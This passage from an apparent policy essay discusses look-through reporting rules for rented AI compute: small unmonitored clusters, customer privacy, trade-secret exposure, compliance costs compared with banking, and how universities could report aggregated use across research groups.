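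The objection is stronger for small clusters that a developer owns itself, because there is no provider to check the developer as a customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the combination of small clusters as the main problem with exempting them from monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses several responses, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower size limit, and help from internet providers or intelligence agencies. A lower size limit would make monitoring harder and more intrusive. A look-through rule for rented compute cannot replace such measures, so it would have to work alongside them.

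### Objections

Customers may not want a provider to know what they are doing. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme doesn't require access to code or data. It uses identities, chip-hours and the type of cluster, most of which the provider already has. This reply is weaker for a rule that tries to identify the user, because the Singapore firm would have to disclose its client. Logging everything each user does would be even more intrusive. Bulgaria's CRS data was hacked, which is a reason to collect names only for large users and delete them after a fixed period.

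Reporting could also expose trade secrets. Anyone who reads that Elm has rented 32,000 chips learns that a large model is coming. A reseller that competes with the provider it buys from would not want to hand over its customer list. It could instead send the names straight to the authority, which would tell the provider only whether it may continue the sale. The authority would still learn the secret, and rival governments might too under an international agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information.

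The cost should be much lower than in banking, because banks have to check every customer and very few companies can spend $350 million on a training run. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that fighting financial crime cost institutions in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. Starting reports at 10% of the limit would bring in customers who spend about $35 million, for whom reporting would presumably be a small expense. Finding the users behind resellers would cost more than the checks Egan and Heim had in mind, and they give no estimate for it.

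Some providers may answer that they already investigate customers who place such large orders. Heim and Egan respond that companies sometimes do only what the law requires, and that private checks do not give the government consistent reports. Providers also check mainly whether a customer can pay, so a hidden user who has the money would pass that check.

Small users would mostly stay below the threshold, but adding up use could catch some of them by accident. A university may rent compute under one account for 200 research groups and pass the threshold even though no single group comes near it. The university could report its total and name only the groups above a set share. It would have to track each group's use, which many universities may already do to divide the bill.
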